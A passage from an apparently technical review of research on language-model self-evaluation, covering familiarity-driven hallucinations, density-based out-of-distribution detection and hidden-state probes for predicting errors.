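The averages also hold only for questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on a set of questions chosen because people often get them wrong. A model that has learned the mistaken belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give that answer in 48 of 50 samples. It may still be right on 96% of all questions where 48 of 50 samples agree, but the agreement can't show that this question is one of the exceptions.

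## The case that language models keep familiarity rather than knowledge of error

The model that keeps answering "Sydney" strongly associates Australia with that city, and the agreement between its samples measures how strong that association is. On the fourth view, hidden states also record how strongly the subject of a question triggers stored associations, which depends heavily on how often the subject appeared in the training text. On this view, right and wrong answers that come from the same association will look alike.

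Take Barack Obama and Chicago. The two names often appear together, because Obama lived in Chicago and taught law there. This helps a model to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago instead of Honolulu. The example comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the main study behind this view. (Their version of the correct sentence is that Obama "studied" in Chicago. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the example contains the kind of error it illustrates.)

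### Errors with and without an association

Cheang and colleagues had two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of Barack Obama is". To test whether a wrong answer depended on an association with the person, they blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed.

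Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking the name cuts the probability of one answer from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the probability falls from 50% to 40%, it is only 0.007 bits.

A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination if it was below. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's counts were similar.

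Earlier work traced how a model recalls a fact. Early layers add stored attributes to the vectors of the subject's name, attention in the middle layers carries them to the last token, and later layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn. Correct answers and associated errors depended on the same steps at the same layers, while unassociated errors depended on them much less.

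In LLaMA, the vectors for the names were also about as long (in norm) for associated errors as for correct answers, but in the middle layers they were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. Names that are common in training tend to get longer vectors, so the researchers measured each person's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular people, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors thus made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular people and 29% of those on the most popular.

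### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. This table gives the AUROCs. The first three rows are probes trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
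| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last-token state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views contain no information about what the model computed, yet they identified LLaMA's unassociated errors about as well as the probability of its answer did. Neither was useful for identifying associated errors. Agreement among five sampled answers did a little better on those, with an AUROC of 0.62, so a model that learned to base its stated confidence on this agreement would still identify them poorly.

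The 0.69 for LLaMA's last-token state is clearly above chance, so the strict view may be wrong that the states hold nothing about truth beyond familiarity. But the probe may only be detecting the kind of question, for instance if LLaMA makes more associated errors about spouses than about dates of birth.

Refusal training gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it refused of questions it had answered correctly. When the researchers fine-tuned it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

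Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how much the training examples have in common. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its state mostly reflects the wording of the question, so unassociated errors have similar states. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5 (1 means vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular). It was about 0.2 for associated errors and correct answers, because each state carried information about a different person. Fine-tuning on associated errors therefore had no obvious shared feature to connect with refusal.

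### Do the labels produce the result?

The labels depend on the same attention pathway that the experiments examine. Blocking attention was bound to affect associated errors strongly, because the researchers had selected them for that effect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the other interventions, which corrupted the vectors of the name and the last token, as independent confirmation.

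The intervention on the name is only partly independent evidence. In a transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, so corrupting a name's vector can change the answer only if later tokens attend to it. If blocking that attention changes an answer a lot, corrupting the vector probably will too. The link with page views is better evidence because the labelling didn't use page views.

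The threshold may also make associated errors look harder to detect than confident errors in general. Blocking the name can shift a prediction much further when the model starts with 90% on one answer than when it spreads its probability over dozens of common names. The procedure therefore probably favours confident errors, so it isn't surprising that confidence can't separate them from correct answers. LLaMA did make 1,406 of these errors, but the AUROC of 0.49 was measured on errors selected partly for their resemblance to correct answers.

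Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided this problem by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on descriptions of some of these people. As ρ rose towards 0.9, detectors based on probability, entropy, attention and linear probes all got much worse. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

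In this experiment, a familiar surname can make a model confident about a person it has never encountered.

Wang and colleagues also tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They sorted the questions by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles. Where this overlap was greatest, most detectors barely beat chance on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, for which they could examine only the outputs, were more confident and more consistent when the overlap was high. These results agree with the controlled experiment, although the overlap doesn't prove that an association caused any particular error.

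They also prove a result for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. Suppose that 99% of the labels in some region of the input space agree. As the training data grow, the predictor's confidence on new inputs in that region approaches 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a threshold below 0.98 won't flag them. They treat this as a failure of detection, but the high confidence is justified because predictions in that region are right 99% of the time. The confidence doesn't show whether a prediction comes from a memorized case or from a pattern.

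### Frequency in the representations

How closely familiarity follows frequency is a separate question. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for traces of frequency in the way models recall facts. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it starts from a vector s for the name and computes a vector o from which it predicts the instrument. The computation passes through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

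o ≈ Ws + b

W is the average, over eight examples, of the matrix that describes how o responds to small changes in s. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that worked.

They computed this score for 24 relations in three models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the training text. In the OLMo models, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with this count and 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone. In OLMo-7B, the average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

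The link was strong enough to estimate frequencies in another model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo-7B to predict how often an object appeared in the training text, using the model's probabilities, its accuracy, and scores for how well the linear formula worked. When they applied the regression to GPT-J, which had a different training corpus, its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression without the linear scores and 31% for always guessing the average. A regression trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo reached only 49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives.

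Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The regression predicted 5,826 when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry.

This is good evidence that a network retains information about frequency, but not that a self-evaluation can read it from a hidden state. The researchers computed the scores from many prompts and from how the network responded to edits, much as JEPA-SCORE requires the encoder as well as its output. Low frequency also does not imply error. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B got 84% of them right with five examples in the prompt.

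Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, compared frequency with accuracy directly, using 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and OLMo-7B's probability of recalling it was 0.93. Even so, frequency barely helped predict whether the model would get a given English fact right. The best frequency threshold was 82% accurate, while always predicting success would have been about 80% accurate, because the model got about 80% of the English facts right. In other languages, the model also recalled some rare facts because it had learned them from English text.

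A hidden-state measure of familiarity may follow popularity only loosely. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes to separate popular Polish people and places from invented ones, then checked whether the probes' scores for real names rose with Polish Wikipedia page views. Average rank correlations were 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, so exposure appears to matter.

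The probes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 still distinguished real names from invented ones, so familiarity in those models may be closer to a yes-or-no signal than to a count. Polish page views may also poorly reflect what was in the models' training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by counting names in the OLMo models' training text, and links the models' judgements of popularity to those counts.

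### Relying on familiarity

Familiarity can be very useful for self-evaluation even if it contains no information about truth. A perfect familiarity detector would accept all of LLaMA's correct answers and associated errors, and reject all its unassociated errors. On the questions that Cheang and colleagues used, it would remove 84% of the errors and raise accuracy from 29% to 71%. If ties count as half, its AUROC would be 0.92.

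An AUROC of 0.92 on a mixture of subjects therefore doesn't prove that a model can detect its own errors. The same detector would score 0.99 for the least popular people but 0.85 for the most popular, where it would miss 29% of the errors. People probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so a test with many obscure names could exaggerate how well the detector works in practice. Real refusal training is also less precise than this ideal. At the refusal rates measured after training on unassociated errors, accuracy on the answered questions would be about 51%, and the model would refuse three in ten of the questions it had answered correctly.

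Models use familiarity to decide whether to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched the hidden states of Gemma 2 models for directions that respond to known or unknown names. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction led it to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. Brzezinka found a larger effect in Gemma-4-12B, where reducing familiarity raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names, and increasing it lowered refusals from 73% to 0% for unknown ones.

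Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 and responded to text about undisclosed or unknown facts. This direction could reflect uncertainty about the particular question, but familiarity alone could also produce an AUROC that high, and they didn't separate associated errors from unassociated ones.

A model can also recognize a name without knowing much about the person. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka asked four Polish models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, internal activity separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Under a strict standard, which required all five sampled answers to be right, that model answered correctly about none of the famous athletes, while the largest, with 11 billion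 parameters, answered correctly about 19. A more lenient standard gave 6 and 33. Familiarity was already near its ceiling in the smallest model, so it couldn't reveal the difference in knowledge between the two models.

Among the famous athletes, signals measured before the model answered were inconsistent at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model but did worse than chance-level controls in another comparison, and 42 athletes are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Agreement among five answers reached an AUROC of 0.87. The models made little use even of the familiarity they had. They refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers, most of which were about obscure or invented athletes.

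*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) had models choose which of two names they recognized better. A model's choices had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with how widely other models knew the names, but of about 0 with its own record on the names it demonstrably knew. The models almost always chose a name they knew over a fictional one. Their choices were therefore a reasonable guide to fame, but not to differences in their own knowledge.

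*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* complicates this account by dividing errors by whether rewording helps. For each question that a model had got wrong, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) varied the wording, the instructions and the way the model sampled its answers. In 62% of cases, at least one version produced the right answer, so the model had the fact but didn't reliably use it. The Obama error could be of this kind if another wording produced "Honolulu". In 36% of cases, the model gave only wrong answers and never expressed doubt.

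When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", that 36% fell to 4%. The share of questions on which it expressed uncertainty at least once and was never right rose from 2% to 32%. The model could therefore express doubt about most of the persistent errors, although a single admission among many versions was enough to count. Methods that read internal states detected the persistent errors better than other uncertainty-based methods. But uncertainty-based methods still missed about half of the errors that remained after the invitation.

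## Whether a good density estimate would be enough

Much of the disagreement so far is about whether a network keeps density information. If it did, and had an accurate estimate of p(x) for every input, it could distinguish common inputs from rare ones, but it might still be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong.

### The case for tying uncertainty to density

In one simple model, ignorance really does follow density. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, start from Bayesian linear regression, which fits a linear formula to the data and tracks how uncertain its weights are. The variance of its prediction at an input x is

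Var(y) = 1/β + 2E(x)/(βN), where E(x) = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x

Here 1/β is the noise in the target (the ambiguity), N is the number of training examples, and Σ describes the spread of the training inputs. The energy, E(x), is the negative log density of x under a Gaussian fitted to those inputs, up to a constant. With 100 one-dimensional inputs whose average square is 1, and β = 1, the part of the variance that comes from ignorance is 0.01 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 10, where the Gaussian density is far lower.

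Park and Blei apply the same condition to neural networks, requiring predictive variance to be proportional to the energy. Their density uncertainty layer adds random noise to each unit's output, and the noise grows with the energy of the layer's input under a Gaussian that the network fits during training. The outputs therefore tend to vary more across repeated runs when the input is improbable. In a toy problem with a gap in the training data, the new layers were more uncertain inside the gap than outside it, unlike several earlier Bayesian methods. They also report more reliable uncertainty and better detection of unfamiliar inputs on small tabular datasets and on CIFAR images.

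But the linear case also shows that density is only a proxy for ignorance. Suppose half the training inputs are at −1, half are at +1, and the model is a line through the origin. There is no training data near 0, yet the regression's uncertainty is lowest there, with E(0) = 0. If the true relationship is such a line, this low uncertainty is justified, because the data and the assumption together determine the answer. The fitted Gaussian therefore gives the right uncertainty at 0, which the true density of the inputs would overstate.

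### Unfamiliar images with higher density

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models were not good at catching inputs that a classifier shouldn't judge. Researchers had expected them to be, because these models learn p(x) directly. The main model in the study was Glow, a normalizing flow, or invertible network, that maps images to vectors of the same size with a Gaussian distribution. Because no two images map to the same vector, the change-of-variables formula gives the model's density exactly.

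They reported density in bits per dimension, the negative log density divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the first gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A Glow trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of assigning higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

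Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that images of house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with about the same average pixel values but less variation. A Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, even though in thousands of dimensions almost no samples land near it. Making images greyer, which moves their pixel values towards the middle, raised their density. But when Lu and colleagues later added a trace of noise to the house numbers, their density dropped below CIFAR-10's, even though their pixel variance barely changed (from 0.05023 to 0.05027, compared with 0.06262 for CIFAR-10). Variance therefore can't fully explain why the house numbers had the higher density.

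Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the blame on entropy. The average log density that a model p gives to data from a distribution q is

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

The first term measures how badly the model fits q, and the second is the entropy of q, roughly how varied its data are. Low entropy can outweigh a bad fit. Suppose 40% of a café's orders are coffee and the other 60% are spread evenly over 600 rarer requests. Under an accurate model, an ordinary day's orders average 6.5 bits each. If everybody ordered coffee one day, the average would be 1.3 bits, so the model would assign that day's orders a far higher probability, even though no such day has ever happened.

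### Repairs

A typicality test would catch the all-coffee day, because it flags inputs whose log density is either unusually high or unusually low. But it misses unfamiliar inputs whose log density is ordinary.

Another repair divides p(x) by a second density, q(x), that describes where odd inputs might come from. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this likelihood ratio is the right quantity to begin with, rather than a patch. Li and colleagues agree that p(x) alone doesn't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar inputs ranks −3 as more suspicious than 2, although −3 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more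 suspicious gives 0.92, and a terrible density model approaches the same score as its centre moves far to the left.

The difficulty is choosing q. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes earlier methods as different guesses at q, such as a model of background statistics or of local detail. It also notes that using p(x) alone amounts to assuming that odd inputs are spread uniformly.

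Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, asked why a flow never generates the house numbers to which it gives such high density. Their answer is that probability is density times volume. A peak 100 times as high as its surroundings but only a millionth of a unit wide contains a ten-thousandth of the probability, so samples rarely come from it. Simple images can vary in fewer directions, which leaves room for such narrow peaks. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of directions around each image from the flow itself, and flag an image if either its density or this number is low. They compared the methods by AUROC, using the same flow for all of them:

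| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs faces | Clothing vs digits | House numbers vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Correction for image complexity | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.939 | 0.771 |
| Density and number of directions | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.951 | 0.987 |

Each heading lists the familiar images first. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction did better than density alone where density fails, but worse in the last column, where density works. The combined method could not do worse than density alone, because its score uses the best pair of thresholds for each test, and one option is to ignore the number of directions. Choosing that pair in practice would require examples of the unfamiliar images, so the last row somewhat overstates how well the method would work.

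None of this explains why the peaks fall on house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work on the inductive biases of flows, the tendencies built into their design. Flows mainly capture local detail and how neighbouring pixels relate, and house numbers share much of that with photographs. Lu and colleagues found some support for this, since even an untrained Glow ranked images somewhat like a trained one, with a correlation of 0.48. But for two networks that predict images pixel by pixel, the correlation started near zero, and they came to assign simple images higher likelihoods only through training, so the design of flows can't be the general cause. *Resultant* (2024) calls the cause unresolved, and researchers are still working on repairs, as in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

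### Density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density model might not solve the problem, whereas all these explanations leave open the possibility that a better model would.

Suppose the waiting time x at a counter, in minutes, has density e^(−x). A wait of 7 minutes then has a density about 1,000 times lower than a wait of 0.1 minutes, and looks like an anomaly. Now record each wait as u = 1 − e^(−x) instead. This loses nothing, because anyone can recover x from u. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which u changes with x:

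p(u) = e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1

Every value of u between 0 and 1 has the same density, so density can no longer identify improbable waits. A typicality test doesn't help, because every point is equally typical. Other coordinates can even reverse the ranking. With v = e^(−2x), the density becomes e^(−x) / (2e^(−2x)) = e^x/2, so the longest waits have the highest density.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any distribution and any positive score that stays above some minimum, there are coordinates in which each point's density equals its score. Fixing the overall distribution doesn't solve the problem either, because in two or more dimensions an invertible map can swap a normal point with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

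Changing coordinates does not change the probability of a *range* of values. Waits over 7 minutes make up 0.09% of the total in any coordinates. But some very narrow range of waits around 40 seconds also makes up 0.09%, and density alone gives no reason to call one range odd and not the other. Likelihood ratios also stay the same, since both densities are divided by the same rate of change, but using them again requires choosing q.

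Researchers disagree about how much this matters for photographs. Kamkari and colleagues argue that if real photographs never look like house numbers, the true density of a house number is zero in all coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two kinds of image are completely separate, because the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to text, which is discrete, although the way a program splits text into tokens can similarly affect the text's probability.

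### Density from an encoder's Jacobian

The waiting-time example is also a simple JEPA, with the map from x to u as its encoder. The map spreads its outputs evenly and stretches distances near x by a factor of e^(−x), which is the density at x. The JEPA-SCORE adds up the logarithms of an encoder's stretching factors, so here it is −x, the correct log-density. But if someone had recorded the waits as u instead, the ideal encoder could leave them unchanged, and every wait would score 0.

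The score of an image likewise measures density per unit of pixel space. Squaring all the brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, would lose no information but would raise the density of dark images relative to bright ones. An encoder could follow the JEPA theorem perfectly, and its scores would still depend on the file format's arbitrary choice of how to encode brightness.

Tests in 2026 gave mixed results. On ImageNet, Lu and colleagues found that the Jacobian scores of I-JEPA and DINOv2 agreed moderately with each other and with a diffusion model's density (rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.57). They agreed about as well with how far JPEG could compress the images (0.51 to 0.66). On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, DINOv2's ranking was unrelated to that of most other models, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they measure how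 common an image is, since they could all be giving simple images higher scores.

*Beyond Generative Priors* uses an approximate score to steer an image generator towards rare images. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest DINOv2 scores, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. The paper suggests that such images are rare on the web, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how many are in DINOv2's training data.

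*LeCellModel* offers a better test because its researchers could count the cells. Across cell types in the human heart, each type's average score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how common the type was. In another experiment, 1 to 10% of the training cells were exposed to an immune signal, and the model was not given labels showing which. When the exposed cells made up more than 1% of the total, the score identified them better than seven other methods in three of four settings. In the fourth, the cells' response to the signal was weak.

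In those three settings, measuring distances or local density among the model's *outputs* did worse than chance. This fits the JEPA theorem, which implies that the outputs have no sparse regions to find. *LeCellModel* also reports that it can't yet separate rarity from the model's own uncertainty, which is the distinction self-evaluation needs.

### Flagging inputs, predicting errors and abstaining

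Density is most useful for flagging odd inputs, if the coordinates reflect the differences people care about. Feature density flagged odd inputs well for house numbers in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, and JEPA-SCORE did so for cells. If someone can roughly describe the odd inputs in advance, a likelihood ratio works better.

Postels and colleagues found, using altered photographs and street scenes, that density predicts errors less well than confidence does. An X-ray from a new hospital may look unusual but still be easy to read, and Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks to cope with such changes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that density can still add useful information to confidence.

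Deciding when to abstain also depends on how bad an error is compared with abstaining. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as handing the case to a person, a program should hand over every case with more than a 10% chance of error. If the network gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and 30% of unfamiliar ones, the program should hand over the unfamiliar ones. But if the network generalizes well and gets only 6% of unfamiliar inputs wrong, handing over 100 of them is as bad as ten errors and prevents only six. A density estimate can't distinguish these two situations without unfamiliar inputs with answers marked right or wrong.

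When no such examples exist, low density is a sensible reason to abstain, because there is no evidence that an error estimate learned from familiar inputs holds for unfamiliar ones. High density is not a good reason to answer, since the input may be ambiguous or may be a question about a famous subject that the model reliably gets wrong.

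## Whether hidden states hold more than the model's outputs

A language model computes its token probabilities from its last hidden state, so that state contains all the information in the probabilities and possibly more. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, a probe on LLaMA's last-token state detected associated errors better than the probability of LLaMA's answer did. If probes regularly separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's outputs do, training has kept information about correctness that the model doesn't fully use in its answers and statements of confidence. If they do no better, either the information is missing or the probes can't extract it.

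Whether a probe outperforms the model's outputs depends largely on which output it is compared with. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways for a model to judge itself. For P(True), the model proposes an answer, reads it back and gives the probability that it is true. For P(IK), where IK means "I know", the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Both worked fairly well, but P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. P(True) is an output because anyone who can see the token probabilities can read it, whereas P(IK) needed training on labelled examples, as a probe does.

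### Reading the tokens of the answer

Most earlier probes read the last token of the question or reply. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared positions throughout the replies of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", probes worked best at "Hartford", the answer itself. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors in two of the models. The first row uses the lowest logit among the answer's tokens (a logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability).

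| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
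| Probe, answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer tokens scored highest in every comparison, though for Llama on trivia it beat the logits by only 0.04. Its lead was largest on the pronoun task, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. A probe trained on such sentences might simply learn to recognize the ones that run against the stereotype, where errors are likely. The probe at the end of the question scored at least 0.80 on this task before the model had answered, which fits that explanation.

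Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another. The probe usually beat chance but rarely beat the logits. Most of the exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. A probe on the hidden state behind the model's usual answer could pick out the questions that drew more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Scattered answers were therefore much easier to detect from hidden states than a consistent mistake like "Sydney".

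Even so, using the probe to choose among the 30 answers raised accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model was mostly wrong or split between two answers. Part of that gain comes from the comparison with majority voting, which always fails on questions where most samples give the same wrong answer.

### Right answers that the model never gives

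A probe can detect that an answer is wrong just by detecting uncertainty, without any information about which answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore tested whether scores computed from a model rank right answers to a question above plausible wrong ones. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured

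K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

They computed K from three output scores (the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True)) and from a linear probe trained on other questions.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right, which makes eight right–wrong pairs. The probability of the answer ranked three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. (The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being right, and "Volvo" 8%. It ranked the answers perfectly, but with a threshold of 50% it would have rejected them all.)

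The probe had the highest K for each of three models on each of four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose P(True) came closer to the probe. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

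This is some of the best evidence that hidden states hold more than outputs, because a probe that compares answers to the same question can't succeed by recognizing hard questions. But the probe was trained on labelled answers, unlike the output scores. Its training also paired the model's own top answer with wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe may partly have learned to prefer well-formed names, since the correct answers that the researchers added came from a database and were probably well formed too. A classifier trained on the text of the same pairs would show how much this matters.

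Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample. The samples included a correct answer for about 44% of the questions, but the probe's top-scored sample was wrong for nearly half of those.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar gap for economic statistics. A linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than the language model's text output, especially for less common statistics.

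### Hidden states and second thoughts

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, state its confidence, judge whether each answer was right, and then answer again. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the first answer. One probe predicted whether the model would judge its answer right, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best baseline scored 0.908, even though it used the answer's actual correctness as well as stated confidence and token probability.

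However, the model's verdict is a poor guide to the truth, since it approved 68% of its wrong answers. Another probe had a target closer to correctness, which was whether the model's replacement for a wrong answer would be right. This probe scored 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the output signals, so the hidden state held some information that the outputs lacked, but not much.

A model's stated confidence may draw on little of the information that a linear accuracy probe uses. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence.

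### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read hidden states before the model had produced a single token. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and a very simple probe. They averaged the states after questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and after those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question with state h then gets the score

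score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2

The control was a classifier trained on a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. These embeddings contain nothing about the tested model's internal state. Both the probe and the classifier were trained only on trivia questions. The AUROCs below are averages over the six models.

| Method | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Olympic medals | School maths problems |
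|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on question text | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Probe on hidden state | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so predicting errors there didn't require access to the hidden states. The probe did much better on most of the new subjects, but no method helped much on school maths problems (GSM8K). The largest model was an exception on simple sums, where its stated confidence beat the probe, 0.913 to 0.835.

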